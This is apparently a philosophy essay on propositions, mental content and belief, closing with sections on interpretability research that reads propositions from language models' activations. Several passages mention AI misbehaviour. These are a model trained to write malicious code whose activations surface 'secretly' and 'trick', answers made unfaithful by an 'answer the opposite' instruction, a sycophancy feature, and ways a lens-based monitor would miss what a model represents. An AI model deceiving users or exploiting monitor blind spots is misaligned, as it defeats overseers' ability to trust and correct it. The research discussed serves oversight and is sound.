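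According to 3:AM Magazine, Gilbert Ryle thought in 1933 that a sentence is about what it mentions, and Nelson Goodman proposed in 1961 that it is about what some of its consequences mention. In 1988 Lewis defined a subject matter as a way of sorting possible worlds into groups, with each world in exactly one group. For the subject matter *how many bridges are closed*, two worlds are in the same group if they have the same number of closed bridges.

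Yablo, in *Aboutness*, instead explains what a sentence is about by the different ways in which it can be true or false. "The bridge is closed or the ferry is cancelled" can be true because of the bridge or because of the ferry. Both can happen on the same day, so the worlds where it is true because of the bridge overlap with those where it is true because of the ferry, which Lewis's definition does not allow. Yablo's account distinguishes the two sentences about the bridge, because the first is true in only one way, by the bridge being closed, while the second can be true with the bridge closed and the mill running or with the bridge closed and the mill idle.

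It is less clear that this helps with mathematics. If ways of being true are just sets of worlds, then "2 + 2 = 4" and "there is no largest prime" each seem to have only one way of being true, which covers every world. One could try to distinguish ways more finely than worlds allow. Hawke, Hornischer and Berto (2024) argue instead, in *Truth, Topicality, and Transparency*, that a content has at least two parts, its truth conditions and its subject matter, and that subject matter cannot be reduced to truth conditions. "Jane is a lawyer", for example, is about Jane's profession. On such a view, the two mathematical beliefs can have the same truth conditions but different subject matters, because only one is about primes.

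The two judgments about Venus, though, both concern the planet's brightness, so subject matter does not distinguish them unless it includes how the thinker thinks of the planet.

### Twin Earth

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam asked whether a person's inner state settles what she means by a word. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Oscar lives on Earth in 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. His duplicate on Twin Earth is in the same inner states and also uses the word "water". Putnam argued that Oscar's word applies only to H₂O and his twin's only to XYZ, so meanings "just ain't in the head". Human bodies contain water, so Oscar and his twin can't be exact duplicates, but Putnam gave a similar example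 with two metals that avoids this problem.

Other philosophers soon applied the example to belief. Oscar's belief that there is water in the glass is true only if the glass contains H₂O, while his twin's corresponding belief is true only if his glass contains XYZ. Philosophers call content "wide" if it depends in this way on a thinker's surroundings, and "narrow" if the two men share it because they are alike inside.

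The main reason for believing in narrow content is that it seems to explain what people do. Both men are thirsty and both reach for a glass, apparently for the same reason. But it is hard to say what that reason is, since only Oscar believes that there is water in the glass. Jerry Fodor suggested that narrow content is a rule that takes a thinker's surroundings and gives a wide content. The rule gives a belief about H₂O on Earth and a belief about XYZ on Twin Earth. But such a rule is neither true nor false, so narrow content of this kind is not a proposition.

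Someone could also reject Putnam's verdict and hold that in 1750 "water" applied to any clear liquid that fills rivers and quenches thirst. If so, the word applied to both compounds, and the twins believed the same thing. Tyler Burge gave an example in 1979 that does not depend on chemistry. A man believes that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines him with the same body and history in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments. There the man's belief isn't about arthritis, and it may be true. Someone who thinks the man used the word in his own sense all along would reject this example too.

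If Putnam and Burge are right, their examples count against any theory on which content is just an item in the thinker's head, such as Russell's 1919 theory. Oscar and his twin have the same images and the same inner words, but their beliefs differ in what would make them true. The examples don't support the independence claim, though. The difference comes from what is in the rivers and how other people talk, and someone who thinks that all contents depend on thinkers can accept both influences. Soames and Hanks can say that Oscar predicates of H₂O that it is in the glass, that his twin predicates this of XYZ, and that these are two types of act.

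The examples are more awkward for Frege, who thought that the sense a person grasps determines what she is thinking of. If Oscar and his twin grasp the same sense, sense does not determine what they are thinking of. If they grasp different senses, nothing inside them explains the difference. Frege could accept that their surroundings partly determine which sense they grasp, but then a thinker can't always tell by reflection which thought she is having.

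### Beliefs about oneself

In "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He was looking for the shopper with the torn sack, to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that he was that shopper and stopped to deal with the sack in his own trolley.

Perry came to believe something he would have put as "I am making a mess", and this changed what he did. Suppose a little earlier he had seen himself in a mirror, failed to recognise himself, and judged that *that man* was making a mess. That judgment already had the content ⟨making a mess, Perry⟩ and was true in exactly the worlds where Perry was making a mess. So his discovery gave him no new Russellian proposition and no new set of worlds.

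Frege could say that Perry had come to think of himself in a way only Perry can, so nobody else could judge what Perry judged when he looked at his sack.

Perry distinguished what a person believes from the state in which she believes it. Before and after he discovered that he was the one making a mess, he believed the same thing about the same man, but his state changed. Anyone who would say "I am making a mess" is in the later state and will tend to check her own trolley. People who share this state each believe a proposition about a different person.

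Lewis drew a different conclusion in "Attitudes *De Dicto* and *De Se*", also from 1979. He imagined two gods, one who sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and one who sits on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows exactly which possible world he lives in, so if propositions are sets of worlds, each knows every true proposition. But neither knows which of the two gods he is. Lewis concluded that a god who found out would be ascribing a property to himself, such as being on the tallest mountain, rather than learning another proposition. On his view, to believe anything is to ascribe a property to oneself. When Ann believes that the bridge is closed, she ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where it is closed.

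Suppose Ann and Dev each think "I am late", and only Ann is late. According to Lewis, they believe the same thing, since both ascribe being late to themselves. What they believe is true of Ann and false of Dev, rather than simply true or false. According to Perry, they believe different propositions, one true and one false. People usually expect a proposition to be true or false once and for all, and also to be what thinkers have in common when they think alike, but it is hard for one thing to do both when the beliefs are about oneself.

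Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2013 that there is nothing special about such beliefs. Perry thought of one man in two ways, as the Babylonian did of one planet, and she too would act differently if she learned that they were the same. This seems right about the sugar, but Lewis's gods are harder to explain this way. Each god already knows that the one on the tallest mountain throws manna, and he could know many other descriptions of that god without knowing that he is the god they describe. A critic can reply that the gods know everything only if propositions are sets of worlds, and the Babylonian example already showed that sets of worlds leave something out.

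None of this makes content mental. A property such as being late is no more mental than a set of worlds, and people could have been late even if nobody had ever thought about lateness.

### Propositions as measurements

Several philosophers think that we use propositions to describe beliefs as we use numbers to describe weights. A bag of sugar that weighs 2 kilograms also weighs about 4.4 pounds, and neither number is part of the bag. Ball makes the same comparison with masses. Robert Matthews's survey *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011) traces the idea to work by Paul Churchland, Hartry Field, Stalnaker, Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Matthews's earlier *The measure of mind* (1994) outlines a version on which belief is not a relation.

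Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, compares "believes that *p*" with what he calls "numerical attitudes", such as "has a mass of *n* kilograms". Putting in a proposition for *p* or a number for *n* gives a complete description. Physicists use relations between numbers to state laws, for example that a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. Similarly, we use relations between propositions to state generalisations about people, for example that someone who believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, will believe that *q* unless she is confused or distracted. This is how we know what Ben will think about the bus once he believes that the bridge is closed. Churchland concluded that everyday talk of beliefs belongs to an empirical theory, which he expected neuroscience to replace. But one can accept the comparison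 without expecting the theory to be replaced, just as the use of numbers in physics is no reason to doubt that things have mass.

Carr explains how such a scale could work, using a simplified version of Stalnaker's account. Before anyone had a temperature scale, people could tell that some things were hotter than others. They could assign a number to each degree of heat, with higher numbers for hotter things, because numbers also come in an order. But not every relation between the numbers corresponds to a relation between degrees of heat. Although 80 is twice 40, a day at 80°F isn't twice as hot as a day at 40°F.

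What matters about beliefs is mostly whether they fit together, and sets are better than numbers for recording this:

- If nobody could rationally hold two beliefs together, we assign them sets with no members in common.
- If holding one belief rationally requires holding another, the set for the first lies inside the set for the second.
- If the beliefs are compatible and neither requires the other, their sets overlap, but neither lies inside the other.

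In principle, we could assign beliefs sets from any large enough collection, even sets of pizzas or stars. But sets of possible worlds also let us represent how beliefs are connected with the world. We assign each belief the set of worlds containing the facts that tend to cause it. For Ann's belief, these are the worlds in which the bridge is closed, because closed bridges tend to cause beliefs like hers. But workmen might leave the barrier out by mistake, causing the same belief when the bridge is open. We therefore have to add that closed bridges cause such beliefs under normal conditions, and it is not easy to say which conditions are normal.

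The measurement view keeps the distinctness claim, since the proposition that describes Ann's judgment is distinct from the judgment, just as the number 2 is distinct from the weight of the bag. It is compatible with the independence claim but does not require it. Mathematicians disagree about whether numbers exist apart from us, but we can weigh sugar without settling that question. The relation claim fails, at least as an account of what judging is. We can say that Ann is related to a proposition, but only in the sense in which the bag is related to the number 2. This also removes Frege's problem about how a mind makes contact with something outside space and time, because Ann can judge without such contact, just as the bag can have a weight without making contact with a number.

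The view also fits an observation of Prior's. If "that the earth moves" named a proposition, someone who fears that the earth moves should fear the proposition that the earth moves. But a cardinal can fear that the earth moves without being afraid of any proposition. Similarly, the bag does not weigh a number. *Propositions and Attitudinal Objects* lists a few verbs, including "believe", "accept" and "assert", for which "that the earth moves" can be replaced with "the proposition that the earth moves", so grammar alone does not rule out that believing is a relation.

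The main objection is that beliefs have no agreed scale. Crane (1992), in *Numbers and Propositions*, points out that we can describe one weight with different numbers, depending on the unit we choose. He denies that we have such a choice with beliefs, because describing Ann with a different proposition attributes a different belief to her. Joseph Melia had replied that we do have a choice, since we can represent the belief that York is north of Leeds as either ⟨York, being north of, Leeds⟩ or ⟨being north of, York, Leeds⟩, and it makes no difference which we pick. Crane answers that the two structures serve the same purpose, since both represent York as being north of Leeds. Choosing between them is like choosing which set to identify with the number 3. Even after mathematicians have settled on a set, a grocer still has to choose between kilograms and pounds, and Crane thinks belief involves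 no such further choice.

Whether the Babylonian has one belief or two depends on whether we take propositions to be sets of worlds, Russellian structures or Fregean structures. A defender of the measurement view might call these different scales, but they differ from kilograms and pounds in this respect. Two bags that weigh the same in kilograms also weigh the same in pounds, and anyone can convert one unit into the other. Given a Fregean thought, we can usually work out in which worlds it is true, but we can't work back from a set of worlds to the thought.

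One reply is that the accounts measure different things. We need to know how the Babylonian thinks of Phosphorus to predict whether she will look for it in the evening, but we need only know which planet she means to find out whether she is right about its brightness. Carr describes a strong form of the measurement view that allows this. It holds that several properties of a mental state are worth measuring and that none has the best claim to be called its content. Whether the Babylonian really has one belief or two would then depend on what the count was for.

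On this version, even the line between content and attitude depends partly on the scale. If someone thinks it probably rained in Leeds last night, we can say that she fully believes a proposition about how probable rain was, or that she has a fairly high degree of belief in the proposition that it rained. Carr argues that these descriptions do not correspond to any psychological difference. But she accepts that a belief and a desire can have the same content and still be different states of mind. Ann's judging and Ben's supposing also lead them to do different things, so a scale that assigned both the same proposition would have to represent that difference in something other than the proposition.

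## Assigning propositions to the internal states of AI systems

Suppose two companies each train a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Given the same traffic bulletin, both models generate text telling drivers that the bridge is closed and suggesting a detour. It is natural to say that both take the bridge to be closed. Internally, each model has only numbers, which are the weights set during training and the activations computed for each text. The two models have different weights and activations, and one may use 4,096 numbers for each word where the other uses 5,120. If the content of a belief were a pattern of activations, these models could never believe the same thing, and neither could keep a belief through further training that changed its patterns.

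Anyone who wants to say that the models agree therefore needs contents that are distinct from the patterns. This is the sharing argument again, and it proves no more here than it did about Ann and Dev. The models may share a type of state, a set of possible worlds, or just a label that we apply to both, as we apply numbers to bags of sugar. Twardowski could say that Ann's and Dev's contents are two items that are exactly alike. That reply is harder to give for the models, because their patterns differ in length and are alike only in what causes them and in what they lead the models to do. An interpreter has to look for the content in those causes and effects.

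### Thought logging

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) sets out a research programme for assigning propositions to the internal states of AI systems in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Interpretability research tries to explain what AI systems do in terms that people can understand, and much of it looks for the concepts that are active in a network. Chalmers argues that identifying concepts is not enough, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition is not enough either, since a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

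Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a "thought logging" system, which would list another system's propositional attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, with a confidence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes *p* may also believe *p or q* for every *q*, and so have infinitely many beliefs. Chalmers suggests that the log could record only active judgments, which he locates in the activations, and leave out lasting beliefs, which he locates in the weights.

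David Lewis posed the same problem about human beings in 1974. He imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Nobody knows that much about a person's brain, but researchers can inspect every weight and activation in a neural network and rerun it with some of them changed.

Getting from these numbers to propositions also requires a theory of what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Chalmers finds two principles in many such theories. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. Some neurons represent edges, for example, because they fire when an edge is in view. According to the use principle, a state represents something if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing. Many philosophers think that neither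 principle is enough alone. The information principle works well for perception but less well for representations of addition or democracy, and the use principle often allows more than one answer about what a state represents.

Many people doubt that a language model has a mind, and so doubt that it believes anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining "generalized propositional attitudes", which do not require a mind. In this sense even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. He also includes map-like states, such as a mouse's representation of where things are, which can be accurate or inaccurate even though their content isn't structured like a sentence.

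Dropping the requirement that a system have a mind makes it easier to say that the system represents something, but no easier to say what it represents. A thermostat, for example, could be said to represent the temperature of the room or that of the metal strip inside it, because its state correlates with both and it turns on the heating when either falls.

### Probes and the Othello board

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a stated piece of information from a network's activations. To find out whether a network represents the key in a story as being in the chest, they run it on many stories, record its activations, and label each story according to whether the key is in the chest. A linear probe then computes

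p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means that we multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the probe answers "yes" if p is above 0.5. Training adjusts w and the constant b until the answers match the labels as often as possible. Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −1. Then w · h + b is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82, so the answer is "yes".

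Li, Nye and Andreas, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), probed language models for the state of small worlds described in text. In one of these worlds, the text states what each of several beakers contains and then what happens to them. The probe had to identify a beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that stated its initial contents. Such experiments had some success, but a network may carry information that it never uses. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) instead tested models by their predictions. The results were less favourable and suggested that the models either did not capture the state of the world or did not use it.

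A well-known experiment on the board game Othello tested both information and use. Two players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, without ever showing it a board. After training, the move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from training every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the network can't just have memorised games.

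They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than the rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, were wrong 1.7% of the time. To test whether the network used this board information, the researchers altered the activations until the probe's output showed the board with one disc flipped. The network's predictions then largely matched the legal moves on the altered board.

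*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that earlier linear probes had done badly because researchers had trained them on the wrong propositions. A linear probe for a disc's colour was right about 75% of the time, while one for whether the disc belonged to the player whose turn it was reached about 99.5%. Nanda and his colleagues could then flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. Scored against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.72 errors before this change and 0.10 after it.

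"There is a black disc on e4" and "there is a disc on e4 that belongs to the player to move" were rival accounts of what the network represented. Black moves on odd turns, so both accounts would have fitted activations from those turns equally well. A researcher would have needed activations from even turns to tell them apart. The second content resembles Perry's discovery that he himself was spilling the sugar, because which discs count as "mine" depends on whose turn it is. But the network predicts the moves of both players, so it needs no notion of itself.

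The network may still represent colour, since colour follows from ownership and whose turn it is, and the more complicated probes could recover it. But the evidence suggests that the network represents ownership in a simpler form and uses it to predict moves. This does not explain everything the network does. Late in the game, it often settles on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable, so it may have a shortcut that needs only part of the board.

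### The key in the chest

Stories raise a similar problem about what a probe detects. Suppose researchers train a probe on some truthful stories and test it on 1,000 others. In 500 of these the key is in the chest, in the other 500 it is in a drawer, and the narrator always says where it is. The probe labels 970 of the 1,000 correctly. It may be detecting whether the key is in the chest, or whether the narrator says that it is. Testing it on more truthful stories would not settle which, because the two descriptions give every such story the same label.

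They therefore write 200 stories with a mistaken narrator. In 100 of them, the narrator says the key is in the chest, although her brother has moved it to the drawer. In the other 100, she says it is in the drawer, although he has put it back in the chest. Every story now has opposite labels under the two descriptions. If the probe's output matches the key's location in 184 stories and the narrator's claim in 16, the researchers have good evidence for the first description. If the numbers are reversed, they have good evidence for the second. If the output matches each about half the time, neither description is right, and the probe may detect something cruder, such as how close together the words "key" and "chest" occur.

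A network could easily represent both the location and the narrator's claim in different patterns. To find out what each pattern does, the researchers can alter one and then ask the model where the key is and what the narrator believes. If only the first answer changes, that pattern functions as the model's representation of where the key is.

The results still fit other descriptions of the probe's content. Perhaps the brother always moves the key in the sentence just before the narrator speaks, and the probe detects the content of that sentence. The researchers can vary the order of the sentences, but no finite set of stories rules out every alternative. This is true of any scientific hypothesis, and it is no reason to doubt results that have held up under serious attempts to separate the likely rivals. This does mean that even high accuracy supports only those descriptions of a probe's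 content that the test stories could have refuted.

### Binding a name to a country

Training a separate probe for every proposition won't work if the aim is to log beliefs that nobody anticipated. A probe for truth in general would avoid this problem, but it raises the question of whether a model believes what it represents. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, instead built propositions from parts. Given the text "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", one probe finds the names and another finds the countries. The remaining task is to match each name to its country.

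They relied on Feng and Steinhardt's earlier discovery that the activations at "Alice" are roughly the sum of two lists of numbers, one that depends on the name and one that works like a tag. The activations at "Laos" contain a matching tag. To locate the tags within the activations, Feng and his colleagues first moved both pairs of tags to their midpoint, so that the model answered at chance when asked who lived where. They then searched for small changes that would make it answer correctly again. Changing 50 of the 5,120 dimensions was enough. When they exchanged two people's activations in only those dimensions, the model answered as though the two had swapped countries.

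Each test text contained six propositions, giving the country, job and favourite food of two people. On texts that followed a simple template, the probes recovered exactly the right six 97% of the time. This fell to 55% when another model had rewritten the texts as short stories, and to 26% on Spanish translations of the stories. These scores understate the method's accuracy, because a single error among the six counts as failure. The probes scored 0.90 on the stories and 0.78 on the Spanish translations when measured by the overlap between the recovered propositions and the right ones.

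The researchers also put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" in front of the texts. On the templated texts, asking the model questions then recovered all six propositions 7% of the time, down from 100%, while the probes still recovered them 98% of the time. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that models often represent the world of the text faithfully even when their answers are unfaithful. That interpretation is reasonable, but in all these texts the people live where the text says they live, so the probes may have recovered what the text says, which the instruction does not change. Texts with mistaken narrators would be needed to distinguish representing what the text says from representing what is true in its world.

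The probes also cannot represent negation. They pair a name with a country and infer "lives in" because the second item is a country. If the activations for "Greg" and "Peru" also matched in "Greg does not live in Peru", the procedure would output that Greg lives in Peru. So it solves part of Chalmers's problem, since it identifies who lives where, but it could not distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans".

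*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes another set of dimensions that carry binding. Their position varies from text to text in a regular way, and their structure survives when the researchers shuffle or remove parts of a text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which objects move between boxes, followed by a question about one box. It compared probes for the location of every object with probes for the contents of the box in question, all applied at the last word before the answer. If a model's activations at that point revealed only the contents of that box, a thought log of its active judgments would be short, because the model would work out many of its answers only when asked.

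### Facts, features and unspoken words

Other methods start from how a network uses its activations. Chalmers describes causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used in 2022 on the language model GPT-J. They gave it the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", and restored the original activations one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. Apart from the last layer, just before the output, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. Researchers can retrain that layer so that the model outputs "Rome", and it will then advise people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome.

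The apparent change of belief is fragile. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model does not complete the sentence with "the Eiffel Tower". Models also seem to handle "cheese" and the French word "fromage" separately, which suggests that the method finds something tied to particular words. Someone who had really come to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would draw many more conclusions from it than the edited model seems to. A single failure to recall the fact in reverse would not matter much, since people also recall some facts more easily in one direction than the other. The method also requires researchers to choose each fact in advance, so it can't produce an open-ended log.

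Sparse autoencoders do not have this last limitation. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer, and it is sparse if only a few units in that layer are active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million units on the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Around 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have a meaning people could identify, though the researchers relied on Claude itself to judge this. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively.

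A record of the active units would list features, and Chalmers points out that not all features are concepts. A unit for sycophancy was active when the model flattered people, but someone can flatter people without thinking about flattery or even having the concept. A few units might stand for whole propositions, but there can't be one for every proposition. Chalmers suggests combining autoencoders with something like the binding probes of Feng and his colleagues, and admits that much work remains.

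In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published another way of finding active concepts, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their "Jacobian lens" measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, where the model chooses its words. For each layer ℓ, they compute

J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

over a thousand sample texts, taking into account effects on later words as well as the next one. Applying J_ℓ to a particular set of activations gives a score to every word in the model's vocabulary. The words with the highest scores are those that the activations generally dispose the model to say, whether or not it says them this time.

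When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens, although the model never wrote them. In a model that other training had disposed to write malicious code, "secretly" and "trick" appeared. When the researchers suppressed the part of the activations that the lens picks out, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. So there is evidence that the model uses this information as well as carrying it. But the basic lens gives a list of single words, and "trick", "user" and "model" would be on it whether the model planned to trick the user or the user planned to trick the model.

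Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the activations that the lens picks out contain the missing information. They used sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor, and varied the grammar so that word order did not indicate who did what. In three models with openly available weights, a linear probe on the full activations identified the roles almost perfectly. A probe restricted to what the lens picks out did worse than one restricted to a random selection of the same size. In two of the models, pushing the activations in a direction associated with a role changed whom the model named as the doer, but there was no sign that this changed the underlying binding.

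Removing the most active lens directions damaged binding specifically in only one of the three models. Gurnee and his colleagues studied different models, so the result may not carry over to Claude. In the models tested, though, a monitor that relied on the lens would miss a difference that the models represent.

Some researchers instead train models to describe activations in sentences, which can express both roles and negation. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt took this approach in *LatentQA*. In *Natural language autoencoders produce unsupervised explanations of LLM activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues aim to obtain such descriptions without being given correct ones. These descriptions look much more like a thought log than a list of features does.

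But the problem of rival contents arises here too. Suppose one network describes some activations as "The key is in the chest", and a second network can reconstruct the activations from this sentence. If all the stories are truthful, the second network might reconstruct them just as well from "The narrator says that the key is in the chest". A fluent sentence is more specific than a list of words, but the extra detail may come from the network that wrote the sentence rather than from the activations.

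### Words or the world

A language model learns mostly from text, so its states might represent facts about words rather than about bridges, keys or cities. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes on the Llama-2 models could predict where places are and when historical figures died. They took this as evidence that the models have learned more than superficial statistics.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors. A static word vector is a list of numbers, the same in every sentence, that summarises which other words a word tends to occur with. On the same places and people, these vectors accounted for 50 to 59% of the variation in location and 42 to 57% of the variation in year of death. The paper's own probes on Llama-2-7B did clearly better, at 87% and 78%, but more than half of what they recovered was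 available from word associations alone. For example, the names of places further east tended to have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising".

Barenholtz also used static vectors trained on Wikipedia, each representing a particular person or place, not just the words in its name. These did as well as Llama-2-7B on years of death and came closer to it on locations, though their typical error was about 2,450 kilometres and Llama's was about 760. Much of the language model's advantage came from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. With all the vectors and activations he used, leaving a whole continent out of the probe's training made predictions for that continent worse than always guessing its average location. This suggests that the probe was not reading coordinates from a map of the world, although a linear probe might also fail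 to read a map that the network stores in a more complicated form.

Barenholtz's results show that some published evidence fits two hypotheses equally well, as the truthful stories did, but he does not conclude that language models have no models of the world. A state that arises from associations between words is not necessarily *about* words. A woman who has never left Leeds may know Australia only from books, but she believes that Canberra is its capital, not that certain words occur together. Similarly, Ann's belief about the bridge correlates better with the presence of the barrier than with the state of the bridge. If workmen leave the barrier up by mistake after the bridge reopens, she will still believe that the bridge is closed, and we say that she is wrong about the bridge, not that she is right about the barrier. An interpreter who assigned each state the proposition it correlated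 with best would hardly ever find a false belief.

The way Ann uses her belief favours the view that it is about the bridge. She takes another route, and if she sees cars crossing, she gives up the belief even though the barrier is still there. One could look for similar evidence in a language model, for example by testing whether it revises its advice when a later report says the bulletin was a mistake. But the model's evidence and its usual actions are both text, so there are fewer cases in which a state about bridges and a state about reports of bridges would lead to different behaviour.

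In Othello, the rival propositions are even harder to separate. The rules, the starting position and the list of moves together determine the board, so in any legal game "There is a black disc on e4" is true exactly when a certain complicated claim about the list of moves is true. One could be true without the other if someone knocked the disc off a real board. One can argue that the network represents the board because that is the simplest description of the pattern it uses to predict moves, but a critic can answer that this only shows which description we find simple.

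Chalmers calls it a tricky question whether a language model's beliefs are about words or the world. He thinks language models can at least represent the structure of the non-linguistic world, and that they arguably inherit the meanings of their words from the people who wrote their training texts. If they do inherit these meanings, a model's word "water" stands for H₂O because ours does, and the same network trained on Twin Earth would have beliefs about XYZ. An interpreter who examined only the activations could not tell whether the beliefs were about H₂O or XYZ.

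He offers three replies to this difficulty. Interpreters can take facts about the environment into account, but they must know which facts are relevant. They can restrict themselves to narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal states. Or they can use the environment where they know enough about it and otherwise use a description such as "the clear liquid around here". This last option seems good enough for predicting what a model will do, since the two networks would give the same advice about putting out fires. However, "around here" has to mean around the people who wrote the texts, not around the computer.

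### Is there one right log?

The difficulty about Othello suggests that there may sometimes be no fact about which proposition a system represents. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that this threatens thought logging in general. It considers Quine and Davidson's interpretivist view that having certain beliefs and desires consists in being assigned them by the best interpretation. Incompatible interpretations may satisfy every constraint equally well. There is then no unique sequence of beliefs and goals for a log to record, and the log depends on choices the interpreter made beforehand.

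Suppose an AI agent sends every lorry round by the motorway. One interpreter says that it believes the bridge is closed and wants the lorries to arrive early. Another says that it believes the bridge is open and wants them to arrive late. If the agent then pays for a faster ferry, the second interpreter can say that it believes the ferry is slower. She can keep changing the beliefs she attributes to the agent so that the desire stays the same. Her interpretation soon becomes absurd, since the agent has read the timetable. Interpretivists rule out such interpretations by requiring that an agent's beliefs make sense in light of its evidence. According to the abstract, even a requirement of ideal rationality may allow more than one interpretation, so we must either find stricter constraints or give up interpretivism.

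Chalmers's project is less exposed to this argument than Davidson's, because it can use evidence about the agent's internal states as well as its behaviour. If a pattern inside the agent reliably follows reports of closed bridges, and removing the pattern sends the lorries back over the bridge, that counts heavily against the second interpreter. It does not rule out every rival interpretation, as the list of moves in Othello shows. But the two descriptions in the Othello case agree about every legal game, whereas the two interpretations of the agent disagree about what it wants.

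When two logs both fit, how much this matters depends on whether they give the same predictions. If their predictions differ for a situation that nobody has tried, someone can try it. An engineer who wants to know whether the lorries will arrive does not need to choose between logs that give the same predictions for every possible situation, and a defender of the measurement view could regard such logs as two scales for the same weight. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks, as the abstract suggests, that being trustworthy consists in having the right beliefs and desires, because on that view the logs could still differ on whether the agent deserves trust.

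Others doubt that propositions are the right unit. Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs, and one might expect this even more of AI systems, since they differ so much from the people we developed such talk to explain. Chalmers accepts that "belief" and "desire" may need more precise successors, and that an explanation in terms of the algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better. But such an explanation may be too complicated for people to follow, and may leave out the system's reasons and what different systems have in common. The two models that read the traffic bulletin perform different calculations, but both take the bridge to be closed, and a description of either calculation would miss this similarity.

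He adds that a system can have propositional attitudes without storing anything like sentences. Ann believes that the bridge is not made of cheese, though she presumably has no separate item in her head for that belief. This point is a reply to critics who find no list of beliefs inside a network. It is less help to someone who wants to build a thought log, because a log based on activations can include only what the activations already contain.

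The model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome is hard to describe in any log. It gives travel advice that fits Rome but does not name the tower when asked about Rome. Chalmers suggests treating unstable answers like what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where a person has no definite belief but may have beliefs relative to a context. An accurate entry for this model would need more than a single that-clause, because it would have to list which questions the model answers as though the tower were in Rome and which it does not.

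## Distinguishing what an AI system believes from what it supposes

If a language model is given the prompt "Suppose Paris is in Japan. What currency do people use there?", the right answer is the yen. The model can reach it by combining the supposed location of Paris with what it has learned about Japan. A prompt that put Paris in Italy wouldn't show whether the model had used the supposition, because Italy and France both use the euro. In the Japan case, an interpreter might find a pattern of activations that represents Paris as being in Japan, and might even show that the model uses it to produce "yen". It would still be wrong to record this as a belief, because a good model will answer "France" when then asked, without any supposition, which country to visit to see the Louvre.

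The model might also answer "yen" simply because the word "Japan" has just occurred. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a check for this kind of effect. One of its prompts asserts that George Auriol worked in London and then asks where he worked, although the model's own answer would be Paris. Other prompts mention the competing answer only in a neutral sentence, such as "New York is a city". If the mention changes the answer as much as the assertion does, the model need not have taken up the asserted proposition.

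Chalmers lists supposition as a separate attitude, alongside belief and desire. Meinong thought supposition lacks the conviction of judgment, but it is hard to know what conviction would be in a neural network. A difference in behaviour is easier to look for. Ben uses his supposition about the bridge to work out a detour, but he will still send his van over the bridge unless Ann rings.

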